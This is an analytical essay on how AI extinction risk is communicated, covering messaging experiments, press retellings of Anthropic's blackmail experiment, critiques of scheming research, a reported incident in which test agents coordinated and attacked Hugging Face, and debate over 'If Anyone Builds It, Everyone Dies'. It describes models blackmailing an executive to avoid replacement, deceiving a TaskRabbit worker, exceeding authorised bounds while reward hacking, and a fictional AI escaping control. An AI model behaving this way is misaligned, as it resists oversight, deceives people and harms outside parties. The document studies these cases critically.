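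Wilson had no comparison group, and he asked people to judge their own change of mind just after they read something meant to worry them. Some probably gave the answer they thought he wanted. We can't use his pilot to estimate how much three minutes of explanation achieves, but it is weak evidence against the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction risk.

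People may also respond as much to how a message presents a danger as to the danger itself. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Most warnings about extinction give the number of victims, eight billion, without describing any of them. Fiction could describe one, although a vivid story might also make extinction seem likelier than the writer believes it is.

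Critics of extinction warnings, including some who attacked the 2023 pause letter, say the warnings distract people from the harm AI is doing now. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a source of immediate harms or beneficial, and then rated their concern about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more whichever headlines they read.

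Hoes and Gilardi's result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But it concerns survey respondents, who can rate every risk as serious. Legislators have limited time and must choose which risks to address, so the critics could still be right about them. The result also suggests that a campaigner who cares about both jobs and extinction can mention extinction without losing her audience's concern about jobs.

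### Did concern about losing control really halve?

The same forum summary cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people as showing that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If true, this would be a serious setback for people who spent those two years warning about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, draw on the same survey but write that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control, and that this level is "holding steady". Concern can't have both held steady and nearly halved, so either at least one of these claims is wrong or they are about different questions.

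In June 2025, the foundation's poll surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The 67% must come from an earlier poll. Neither account gives the wording of the two questions or shows that the earlier poll covered the same countries, so there is no good reason to treat the two figures as a trend.

Differences in wording can easily produce a gap this large. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. He also cites a YouGov poll in which 44% thought extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. Someone who treated the YouGov poll as an earlier round of the same survey could wrongly conclude that fear of extinction had halved.

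Other surveys suggest that concern about AI in general is widespread. RAi UK (2026) surveyed 2,055 British adults in June 2026 and found people becoming more cautious about AI. In a survey of more than 3,500 people reported in Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with the technology. But the Seismic survey found that people rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Many voters would welcome regulation but few would change their vote to get it, so advocates look for a harm that makes people angry.

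### What the experiments left unmeasured

| Experiment | Participants | What they did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 in the US | Chose the best and worst of four messages, 15 times | Which messages people prefer to others |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 in Britain | Read about harms from AI | Willingness to act; petition signatures |
| Hoes and Gilardi | About 10,800 in the US and Britain | Read news headlines | Concern about different risks |
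| Wilson | 100 in the US | Read one of four texts | Self-reported change in concern and support for regulation |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | 1,794 in three countries | Read a story | Concern before and after |

None of these measures shows what people understood. Someone who signs a petition after reading about water use may think that drought is AI's worst effect. She may be right about the water and still not know that the writer is most worried about something else. Ratings of concern have the same limitation, since a reader can become much more worried about the wrong thing.

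Campaigners have been choosing between messages without knowing whether readers understand the writer's concerns. They could find out cheaply by adding two questions to the end of a survey, asking what the writer of the message thinks is the biggest danger and what would fix it. A jobs message might get twice as many signatures as an extinction message while leaving most readers wrong on both questions. An extinction message might also do badly if readers answered that the fix was to unplug the machine.

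### Whether near harms lead people on

Trippenbach and colleagues want public concern to extend beyond jobs and children. They argue that anger about a chatbot's part in a suicide could lead to laws that require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose legal liability and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could then use the same powers against larger dangers. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

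A supporter of leading with near harms points to Britain's Online Safety Act. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful material Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Public anger about her death helped produce a broad law with a regulator that can keep extending its rules. The government later extended the act to cover AI chatbots. So a law that begins with a narrow harm can grow. But this one has grown to cover more ways online services hurt their users, and an AI that escapes its developer's control is a different kind of problem.

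Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns could stall at age limits, parental controls or content warnings. Existing cases show how this might happen. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, responded to lawsuits over teenagers' deaths by barring people under 18 from open-ended chats. That may protect children, but it doesn't make the underlying models easier to control. In Uruguay, campaigners discovered that a planned Google data center would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. ZNetwork reports that the project went ahead after Google made it smaller and dropped plans to cool it with water. This was a victory for people worried about drinking water, but it achieved little for anyone who had joined them to slow down AI.

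A remedy for a near harm can increase the larger danger. In June 2026 Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both proposed that the American public should own shares in AI companies. This would spread the gains from automation more fairly, but it would also give every voter a financial reason to want those companies to grow quickly. A campaigner who had won support by talking about inequality would then have to ask those supporters to vote for measures that would reduce their dividends.

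Another example is an article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence (2025). Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a facial recognition error. The article says activists rallied around his case and forced San Francisco and other cities to ban the technology. The chronology is wrong for San Francisco, which passed its ban in May 2019, about eight months before the arrest. But the article uses the case to make a sound point, that campaigns against particular harms "remain disparate and localized" and haven't combined into a movement about larger risks.

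The British index allows a rough calculation of when an advocate who cares only about extinction would do better to lead with near harms. Suppose its scores are proportional to the number of people who act, so that the jobs argument moves 58 people for every 14 moved by the extinction argument. Jobs is then the better choice if more than 14 ÷ 58, or about 24%, of the people it moves later support measures against losing control of AI. For environmental harm, the figure is 14%. Those rates don't seem impossible, but none of the experiments followed people to see how many later support such measures. Hoes and Gilardi's main finding doesn't provide this evidence either, because it concerns how extinction headlines affect concern about present harms, not how arguments about present harms affect support for measures against losing control.

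The calculation also assumes that the resulting law does nothing by itself to reduce extinction risk. If a campaign about children leads to mandatory testing by an agency with access to unreleased models, it could reduce that risk even if no parent ever thinks about superintelligence. The agency would still need the right tests. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed, though staff who already have access could add a test for that later. Leading with near harms therefore seems most promising when the remedy gives someone general authority over powerful systems, and least promising when the company can satisfy everyone with an age check or a different cooling system.

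### Speakers with one worry and speakers with two

Many people who talk about near harms are stating their real concern, not substituting it for another, like a farmer who opposes a data center because of his well. Plenty of people also worry about both their children's chatbots and extinction, and are free to campaign on whichever they like. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes advocates as divided between those who address immediate harms and those who put extinction first, but one person can belong to both groups.

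The difference shows when someone offers to fix the near harm. If the company stops using water for cooling, a campaigner who cares mainly about water will be pleased, but one who chose the issue because it scored 100 will have to find another objection, and the council will notice that her complaint keeps changing. Her allies may notice too. The farmer, who gave up his evenings for what he thought was a shared cause, could reasonably feel used. ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes drew a similar suspicion two years later.

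Trippenbach and colleagues are open about their motives in the paper, but a parent who sees an advertisement about chatbots won't have read it. If the advertiser thinks chatbots are a serious danger to children and asks for a law that would protect them, the parent loses little by not knowing what else the advertiser fears. The parent loses more if the advertiser thinks the harm is trivial, or wants a law meant mainly for another purpose and doesn't say so. To avoid misleading parents, an advertiser could state the larger concern on the page the advertisement links to and answer plainly when a reporter asks about it.

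Coalitions make it easier for a speaker to raise a harm the audience already understands while being open about her own reasons for speaking. The British think tank IPPR describes a growing "anti-AI coalition" that includes protests over extreme risks, disputes about copyright and campaigns for children's safety. In such a group, a speaker can say that she came because she thinks AI could escape human control, that the man beside her came because he worries about his daughter, and that both want companies to test their systems before selling them.

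## Anthropic's blackmail experiment in public debate

Few people have experienced an AI escaping human control, which may be one reason messages about it do poorly. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment with a scenario that is easy for office workers to picture. An AI assistant reads in the company's email that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair, and it threatens to expose the affair. Anthropic described the experiment's limits along with the result, but many people who repeated the result left out the limits.

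### The scenario and the rates

Anthropic first reported the behavior in May 2025 in the system card, the safety report it released with Claude Opus 4. Researchers had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it fictional emails. As Willison quotes the card, the emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

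A month later, in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic reported on 16 models from several developers. An "agentic" system can act through tools such as an email account, and misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people intended. In the main version, the researchers told the assistant, named Alex, to promote American competitiveness. Alex then read that an executive was about to change the company's direction and would shut the assistant down that afternoon.

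| Model and version of the test | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, main version | 96% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, main version | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, main version | 79% |
| OpenAI's o3, adapted version | 9% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, adapted version | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4, when it wrote that the situation seemed real | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4, when it wrote that this seemed to be a test | 6.5% |

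The researchers also varied the story to see what caused the blackmail. Either the threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could lead to it on its own. When they removed both, blackmail all but disappeared. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

Anthropic wrote in its report that the scenario forced models to choose between failing and doing harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. It added that the important facts appeared close together in a short series of emails, which may have made blackmail look like the expected next step in the story. The company knew of no case of a model behaving this way in real use.

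### What each retelling lost

Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) included the most important condition, that the blackmail happened in simulations, in its headline but not in its first sentence, which said that the model resorted to blackmail "when told it would be taken offline". The next sentence made clear that this was a test by describing the fictional company and the emails, but it didn't mention that the researchers had left the model no other way to save itself.

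The same article then reported that Anthropic was raising its safeguards to a level meant for systems that increase the risk of "catastrophic misuse". Both statements were true, but a reader who saw them together could easily conclude that the blackmail had prompted the new safeguards. Anthropic had actually raised them because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

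The Jerusalem Post mentioned the simulated company but misdescribed the percentage. It reported blackmail and other misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but the 96% refers to repeated runs of one scenario. The wording suggests that the misconduct occurred across many different situations, which makes the behavior seem far more general.

The headline of Analytics Vidhya's *AI Will Blackmail, Snitch, Even Kill For Its Hidden Agendas* omits nearly all of the experiment's qualifications. "Will" turns something that models did in a test into a prediction about AI in general. "Kill" comes from an even more artificial test, in which many models canceled an emergency alert that would have saved a trapped executive. The agenda was not hidden, because the researchers had written the model's goal into its instructions. The article also says that models behaved well when they knew it was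 a test and "only went rogue" when they thought it was real, but the blackmail rates were 6.5% and 55.1%, so there were exceptions in both cases.

Another retelling, PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, added a motive by telling readers that models choose harmful actions "to protect themselves and their mission". The article said that the experiment was a simulation, and its headline mentioned the pressure on the models. The experiment showed what the models wrote and under which conditions, but the motive is an interpretation that researchers still dispute.

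Limited space doesn't excuse these omissions. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* says in one short paragraph that the tests were controlled simulations, that Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real deployments, and that harm had seemed the only way for the models to keep their goals or avoid replacement. The paragraph is still alarming, but fewer people are likely to repeat it because it is duller than a headline about an AI that kills.

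Fortune (2025) raised concerns about how such headlines affect the companies that run tests. Reporters had taken phrases such as "will scheme" from a 120-page document that Anthropic did not have to make so detailed. A company can avoid such headlines by not testing for blackmail, and Fortune's writer, who described Anthropic as "transparent", asked whether the backlash would discourage others from being as open.

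Something similar had happened in 2023, when the system card for GPT-4 described how the model, by claiming to be blind, got a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The story reached *The New York Times* in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds the rarely quoted details that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had also done the browsing, because the model couldn't access the web.

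### An experiment designed to be described

In March 2026, Willison (2026) posted a remark that an unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team had made to Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a writer for *The New Yorker*. The researcher said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment.

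The blackmail story could be useful to people who brief officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, says that few officials worry about catastrophe partly because nothing has yet happened that the public could recognize as a warning of it. The post also estimates that a single half-hour meeting achieves almost nothing, because people have to hear the same message several times from independent sources. An official can repeat the blackmail story to a colleague more easily than a graph.

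The remark doesn't change what the models wrote or how often they wrote it. Doctors also show smokers photographs of diseased lungs for their effect, and the disease in them is real. The purpose still matters, because a team that wants a vivid result has a reason to keep revising its scenario until it gets one. Summerfield and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

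Suppose a team drafts twenty scenarios, and a model blackmails someone in 96% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other nineteen. The average across all twenty is 4.8%. A report on the one scenario would be accurate and would settle whether the model can ever blackmail someone, but it would be a very poor guide to how often the model does so. Even the 4.8% would depend on which scenarios the team happened to think of.

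Anthropic's report isn't filtered evidence, because it tells readers that Anthropic built the scenario to force the choice, but a campaigner who gives a legislator only the 96% figure is filtering it. She could tell him, "Researchers built a situation where blackmail was the only way out, to see whether a model would ever do it, and most of the models they tested did." This keeps what makes the story memorable and explains why the situation was so strange, though "most" needs care because two OpenAI models hardly ever chose blackmail.

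The researcher's remark would trouble a legislator much less if he heard that sentence at the start. If he hears the remark only later, he may feel that he was shown a performance. The remark is also one person's account of why a team did its work, and the study had other uses. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) presented the study as a warning to developers who give models access to company tools. They can act on that warning without deciding how common the behavior is.

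### Contrived scenes and human words

*Lessons from a Chimp* is a paper by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It compares research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that people don't want) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had raised the animals like children collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when it saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

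Summerfield and colleagues suspect that elaborate scenarios prompt models in a similar way. They mainly object that the blackmail study can't show whether a model would do the same in a less contrived setting. They also think the story often makes a finding sound worse than it is. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, might sometimes recommend the first and sometimes the second. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity, but they say many findings about scheming have the same structure. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

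The dessert comparison shows that conflicting instructions can explain a result, but it doesn't make the result harmless. A model with a real email account can send a threat to a real person even while playing a role. The experiment also provides some evidence that the models weren't merely playing along. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far less often in the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test, whereas one would expect more blackmail in those runs if it had been acting out an obvious story. This isn't conclusive, because what a model writes while working on a problem may not reveal what determines its answer.

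Researchers who run such tests usually defend them as existence proofs, in which one clear case shows that a behavior is possible. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of simulated insider trading that claimed no more than this. They reply that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, you have to watch more points to tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. That is a fair answer to anyone who infers a tendency from a single transcript, but Anthropic ran its scenario many times on many models. It also varied the threat and the goal, which is part of what the critics want from a control condition. Running one scenario repeatedly still shows little about other scenarios, so their objection to contrived settings still applies.

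The authors also consider the argument that a danger this large justifies acting on weak evidence. They answer that the size of a danger shouldn't change how researchers judge whether it exists, and that unreliable work would discredit the whole field. This seems right about judging evidence, but a government deciding what to do also has to weigh the size of the danger, and can reasonably pay for precautions against something that is only possible. The authors concede that AI changes much faster than apes do, so publishing early may sometimes be worthwhile, though they think the field now favors speed too much.

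Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) have since made a similar demand in *Position*, arguing that many studies describing misalignment in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. One reader feared that such demands would produce "performative" science, in which researchers add procedures for show. The reply pointed to a study in which more test questions would have mattered, because its narrow set had nearly doubled some measured rates of misalignment.

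Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. Summerfield and colleagues object to Anthropic's statement that models are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals", because nobody has shown that models have intentions as people do. *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) goes further, drawing on Nietzsche's complaint that grammar makes us imagine a doer behind every deed. Costa, a philosopher at the State University of Ceará in Brazil, argues that because "Alex blackmailed the executive" needs a subject, readers assume that somebody called Alex exists. She adds that engineers chose the word "agentic" for software that lets a model use tools, then found in their results the agency they had already put into the name. She thinks the main risk comes from incoherent systems combined with people's habit of seeing a person in them, especially in armies and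 companies.

Costa's alternative is hardly reassuring, because an incoherent system can still send the email. Her criticism also fits "to protect themselves" better than it fits "blackmail". Most people use "blackmail" for any message that demands something and threatens to reveal a secret, whoever or whatever produced it. But a speaker who says "to protect themselves" is claiming to know why the model produced the message. The speaker could drop that phrase and keep "blackmail" without making the story much less vivid.

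Avoiding human terms entirely would be hard for anyone. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe seeing human traits in technology as an automatic response that even technical experts have. An experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, bears on whether such terms mislead the public. They analyzed responses from 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Most of them read neutral articles about language models or recommender systems, written in either human or plain terms. The version in human terms said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

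The wording made little or no difference to most of their opinions. A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So an article's claims seem to affect readers' opinions more than whether it says that a model "thinks".

This is some evidence against the critics, but it doesn't cover the cases they care about most. Among people who read about language models, the results were inconclusive for beliefs about whether the AI itself is to blame for harm and whether humans might lose control of it. The neutral articles contained nothing as loaded as the retellings of the blackmail test. Even the frightening articles did not clearly change what people thought about losing control, the belief Anthropic's researcher wanted to affect with a visceral result.

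### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 had a real victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people to use. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of the AI agents involved. In an investigation published on August 26, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

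Fortune called it a "rogue AI attack" in its headline that day. "Attack" is accurate, and so is "rogue" if it means only that the agents went beyond what anyone had authorized. But Analytics Vidhya had used "rogue" for the models in the blackmail test, and readers who remember that story, or *The Terminator*, may picture machines rebelling to save themselves. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That motive is much stranger than rebellion and harder to fit in a headline.

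METR's explanation is also an interpretation. It rests partly on what the agents wrote, so the doubts about reading a model's motives from its text apply to it as much as to the blackmail study. The number of attackers also doesn't show that any one agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack, because the agents were exchanging messages and the idea could have spread from a few of them. For the same reason, the 700 agents can't be treated as 700 independent observations.

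The break-in partly weakens the complaint about contrived settings, because nobody had written a scenario in which attacking Hugging Face was the only way out. Skeptics can reply that this was a hacking test, in which people had asked the agents to break into something and the agents took the task too far. That would make the break-in an extreme case of following instructions badly, but no less serious for Hugging Face.

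People who told the simplified blackmail story were right that AI systems might seriously harm someone outside the lab without being asked to, but they were less right about why. In the popular version, a machine was fighting for its survival. METR's account instead fits the older, less dramatic argument about capable systems with slightly wrong goals. Summerfield and colleagues had accepted that argument in 2025, citing a large literature on models that earn high scores in ways their designers never intended.

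The difference affects what listeners ask for. A legislator who learned about misalignment from the blackmail story might want companies to keep models away from private email, and perhaps to avoid telling models about plans to replace them. Neither precaution would have protected Hugging Face. A legislator who had heard that models may pursue a score by unexpected means would be more likely to ask whether the test was properly sealed off from the internet and who was watching the agents' messages.

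Officials may also treat the break-in as an ordinary security problem. CeSIA's director found the word "cyber" in 518 of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, and "takeover" in one. Officials who read "rogue AI attack" at least learn that no human hacker chose the target. To learn why the agents chose it, they would need a sentence closer to METR's finding, such as "AI agents broke into a real company while trying to work out how a test was scored."

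## The book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the case for bluntness

MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, decided against building demonstrations like the blackmail test. In its 2024 communications strategy, it wrote that a demo can't really show the capabilities MIRI fears most, and that by the time one can, it will be too late. MIRI was glad that others made demonstrations but wanted to focus on stating its whole view plainly. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book whose title states that view, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

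### The decision not to soften

MIRI wanted to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It feared that ordinary bargaining would reduce most bills to ineffective compromises. It argued that legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI smarter than people would kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, which other campaigners talk about shifting.

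Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to build up credibility instead of losing it by being weird. One of MIRI's three reasons for ignoring this advice was that many organizations already took the pragmatic approach, although many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. Outsiders can't check this, but Leahy and Alfour had made the same complaint. Another reason was that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. MIRI cited no evidence for that, and messages about extinction ranked last in the later American and British tests.

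MIRI's main reason was that a milder message can't motivate such drastic action. This argument is more convincing than one that depends on what audiences enjoy hearing. A senator who has heard only about deepfakes has no reason to help shut down the AI industry in every country. MIRI also made a smaller request, asking governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch" that would let them halt AI development later. It made this request right after stating its real goal, so readers of the strategy could see that MIRI wanted more than the switch.

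MIRI accepted that people might discount what it said or stop inviting it to meetings for a while. In return, it expected to keep a reputation for straight talk. It also admitted that it was new to policy work and was very likely making some mistakes. One reader of the strategy objected that MIRI had listed the ways bluntness could fail but not the ways it could do harm. For example, neither major American party had yet made AI risk its own issue, and a loud campaign might push one of them into opposing any action.

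The same reader traced the disagreement to different expectations. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well has a lot to lose from a strategy that makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. MIRI thinks disaster is nearly certain on the current course, so it sees little to lose. But if MIRI is wrong about the odds, its strategy will also harm people who never agreed to it.

### Six words and their conditions

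Most people who see a book's title never read the book. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mentions the view that a book is mainly an excuse for a media blitz, which leaves about a paragraph in the public's mind. MIRI planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. In *Resources for Introduction*, the first page of that reference, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the book covers the entire core argument and that the online material adds background that wasn't essential to it.

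The book's main claim has conditions that its title lacks. According to the passage quoted in a review by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The lines that follow include "We are not exaggerating for effect." A reviewer at the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, who quotes those lines, enjoyed the book but found such absolute statements a little off-putting.

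| Word | What Yudkowsky and Soares mean | What someone who sees only the title may think |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Any company or group, anywhere | The wrong people, such as a hostile state |
| Builds | Builds with methods and knowledge like today's | Builds by any method, ever |
| It | Artificial superintelligence | AI, including chatbots |
| Everyone | Every person on Earth, including the builders | A great many people |
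| Dies | Dies, perhaps only as a side effect of the AI's industry | Dies in a war against robots |

The title's most important omission is that its warning applies to AI built with today's methods. In a footnote to its strategy, MIRI says it would be tragic if humanity never built AI smarter than people, and that it wants humanity to build such AI once people know how to do so safely. Someone who knows only the title would assume that Yudkowsky and Soares oppose ever building superintelligence. "If Anyone Builds It With Today's Methods, Everyone Dies" would have been only three words longer, but much less memorable.

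The book's subtitle does more than its title to explain what "it" means. The subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* in the American edition and *The Case Against Superintelligent AI* in the British one. People usually drop the subtitle in newspaper headlines and conversation, so their audience can take "it" to mean whatever AI they have heard of.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean "dies" literally, but Alexander notes that they present their story of how it could happen as one example and say nobody can know for sure. In that story, told in the middle of the book, an AI called Sable at first needs people to keep its data centers running. Sable secretly releases a virus that causes cancer, and people give it more and more computing power to find cures. Once it no longer needs people, it kills them or lets them die as its factories overheat the planet.

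The title also leaves out any expression of doubt. In a 2023 article for *Time*, which Transformer quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI "under present conditions", he expects everyone to die shortly afterward. The book's title drops both "under present conditions" and "I expect".

Leaving doubt out of the title changes little for Yudkowsky and Soares. Alexander finds MIRI cagey about numbers but guesses that it puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99%. If he is right, a reader who takes the title as a certainty overestimates the risk by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The title also keeps the "if", unlike the shorter "AI will kill us". It fairly summarizes how likely they think the outcome is, but misleadingly simplifies what they object to building.

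The title is much less accurate as a summary of other people's views. Suppose a campaigner who thinks the title has a 20% chance of being true repeats it to a friend who starts at 1%, and he believes her completely. His estimate rises to 100%, which is 80 points above hers, when before it was only 19 points below. She would fail the Bayesian honesty test, though Yudkowsky and Soares could say the same words to almost anyone and pass.

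### Reviewers who accept the danger

Alexander thinks the danger is serious but not nearly certain. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, but thinks it is hard to argue that the chance of the full nightmare scenario within a decade is below 5 or 10%. He would recommend the book to ordinary people as an introduction.

Much of Alexander's disagreement is about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. In the Sable story, a new technique lets the AI become much smarter by running on more chips at once, and it escapes its developer's control before anyone notices. Alexander thinks this technique is an extra assumption that happens to produce exactly the sudden jump more moderate people doubt. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, he writes, they should have spent more time defending it. He helped write *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes misaligned gradually and companies have some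 time to test it and catch problems.

Alexander also objects to how frankly the book describes enforcing a ban. Countries would sign a treaty, monitor large collections of advanced chips and, as a last resort, bomb data centers in states that refused, even if those states threatened nuclear war. Hostile critics often quote this part. Alexander would have said only that the ban would follow the standard arms control playbook. This palatable framing would probably have drawn fewer attacks. But many readers wouldn't guess that "the standard playbook" includes air strikes on a country with nuclear weapons, and the book loses support by making this clear.

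The philosopher William MacAskill also takes the risk seriously but rejects the title's certainty. His mini-review is among the critiques listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a list of sources for a video about the book. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* took the title as its authors meant it, as "neither hyperbole nor metaphor", and called the argument urgent but not well developed.

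Yudkowsky defended the book's tone before publication, accepting that it might put some people off but saying that someone "just has to say what's actually happening" and see how the world responds (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). This answers critics of his tone but not Alexander, who thinks the situation is less certain than Yudkowsky claims.

Alexander also noticed that moderates and MIRI both say they won't adjust their message for publicity, yet each thinks its sincere message also happens to be the most effective one. Each might be right about a different audience. But people have a motive to believe that what they already want to say will work, and neither side has tested its belief against the other's.

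### The charge that nothing could refute it

The co-founders of Mechanize, an AI company, gave the book a harsher review in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They say their own critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is that the book relies on parables where it needs evidence. They argue that a theory about how training works should make predictions about today's systems, and that one that makes none is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

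Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI toward a goal doesn't reliably give it that goal. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could adjust only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas AI training directly adjusts every setting in the system. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably grow up to condemn it.

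The book's online supplement cites six kinds of bad behavior in current systems as evidence, including the blackmail test, cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". It says they look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are rare and are human vices, not alien ones. One reader of their essay thought this distinction missed the point, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too.

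The two sides also disagree about how much a chatbot's good behavior shows about its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that friendliness is weak evidence, because the chatbot's makers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. But nobody trained the coworker by rewarding every display of kindness, and we already know a lot about what people want.

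Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives even odds to the alien-drives theory and the rival theory that making AI nice is easy. A new model has an 80% chance of behaving well in public if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 95% chance if the rival theory is. If the model behaves well, the reader's confidence in alien drives falls from 50% to about 46%. If it behaves badly, her confidence rises to 80%. So Yudkowsky and Soares can, without contradiction, treat bad behavior as stronger evidence than good behavior, but they have to count good behavior as some evidence against their theory. If they published figures like these, people could test the theory.

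Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, but they also write that it would most naturally predict that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. If the theory predicts that, it is falsifiable, and they think the evidence counts against it. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares keep explaining new evidence after it arrives instead of predicting it.

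Commenters on MIRI's strategy had argued about this the year before. One said Yudkowsky's answer was that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps toward them, and called it a cop-out. Another pointed out that we can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. A third replied that a climate forecast for 2100 normally comes with one for 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be before then. The third commenter's point seems fair. Yudkowsky and Soares needn't have predicted chatbots, but they should be able to name something that would make them less worried if it happened.

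The last dispute is about whether people can fix problems with AI as they arise, as they did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety methods must work the first time an AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone, because there will be no second attempt. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but, like Microsoft, can't take over the world. The supplement answers a similar objection with a story about captive dragons that will roast their owners once they mature, however fast they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons are imaginary, whereas real chatbots have become much easier to control with each version.

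The break-in at Hugging Face eight months later didn't settle the argument. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, as a plausible risk because it had already happened. METR's account of agents trying to work out how a test was scored closely fits that risk, but it also fits the claim that training produces aims nobody intended.

### Blunt words that mislead

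Matthew Barnett had separately argued that strong language about AI can hide a speaker's reasons. His hypothetical example is someone who opposes OpenAI's strategy because the company is "selfishly gambling everyone's life in a dark gamble to make themselves immortal". Each part of that description is defensible, since OpenAI's leaders say AI could be very dangerous and people there may well hope it will help them live longer.

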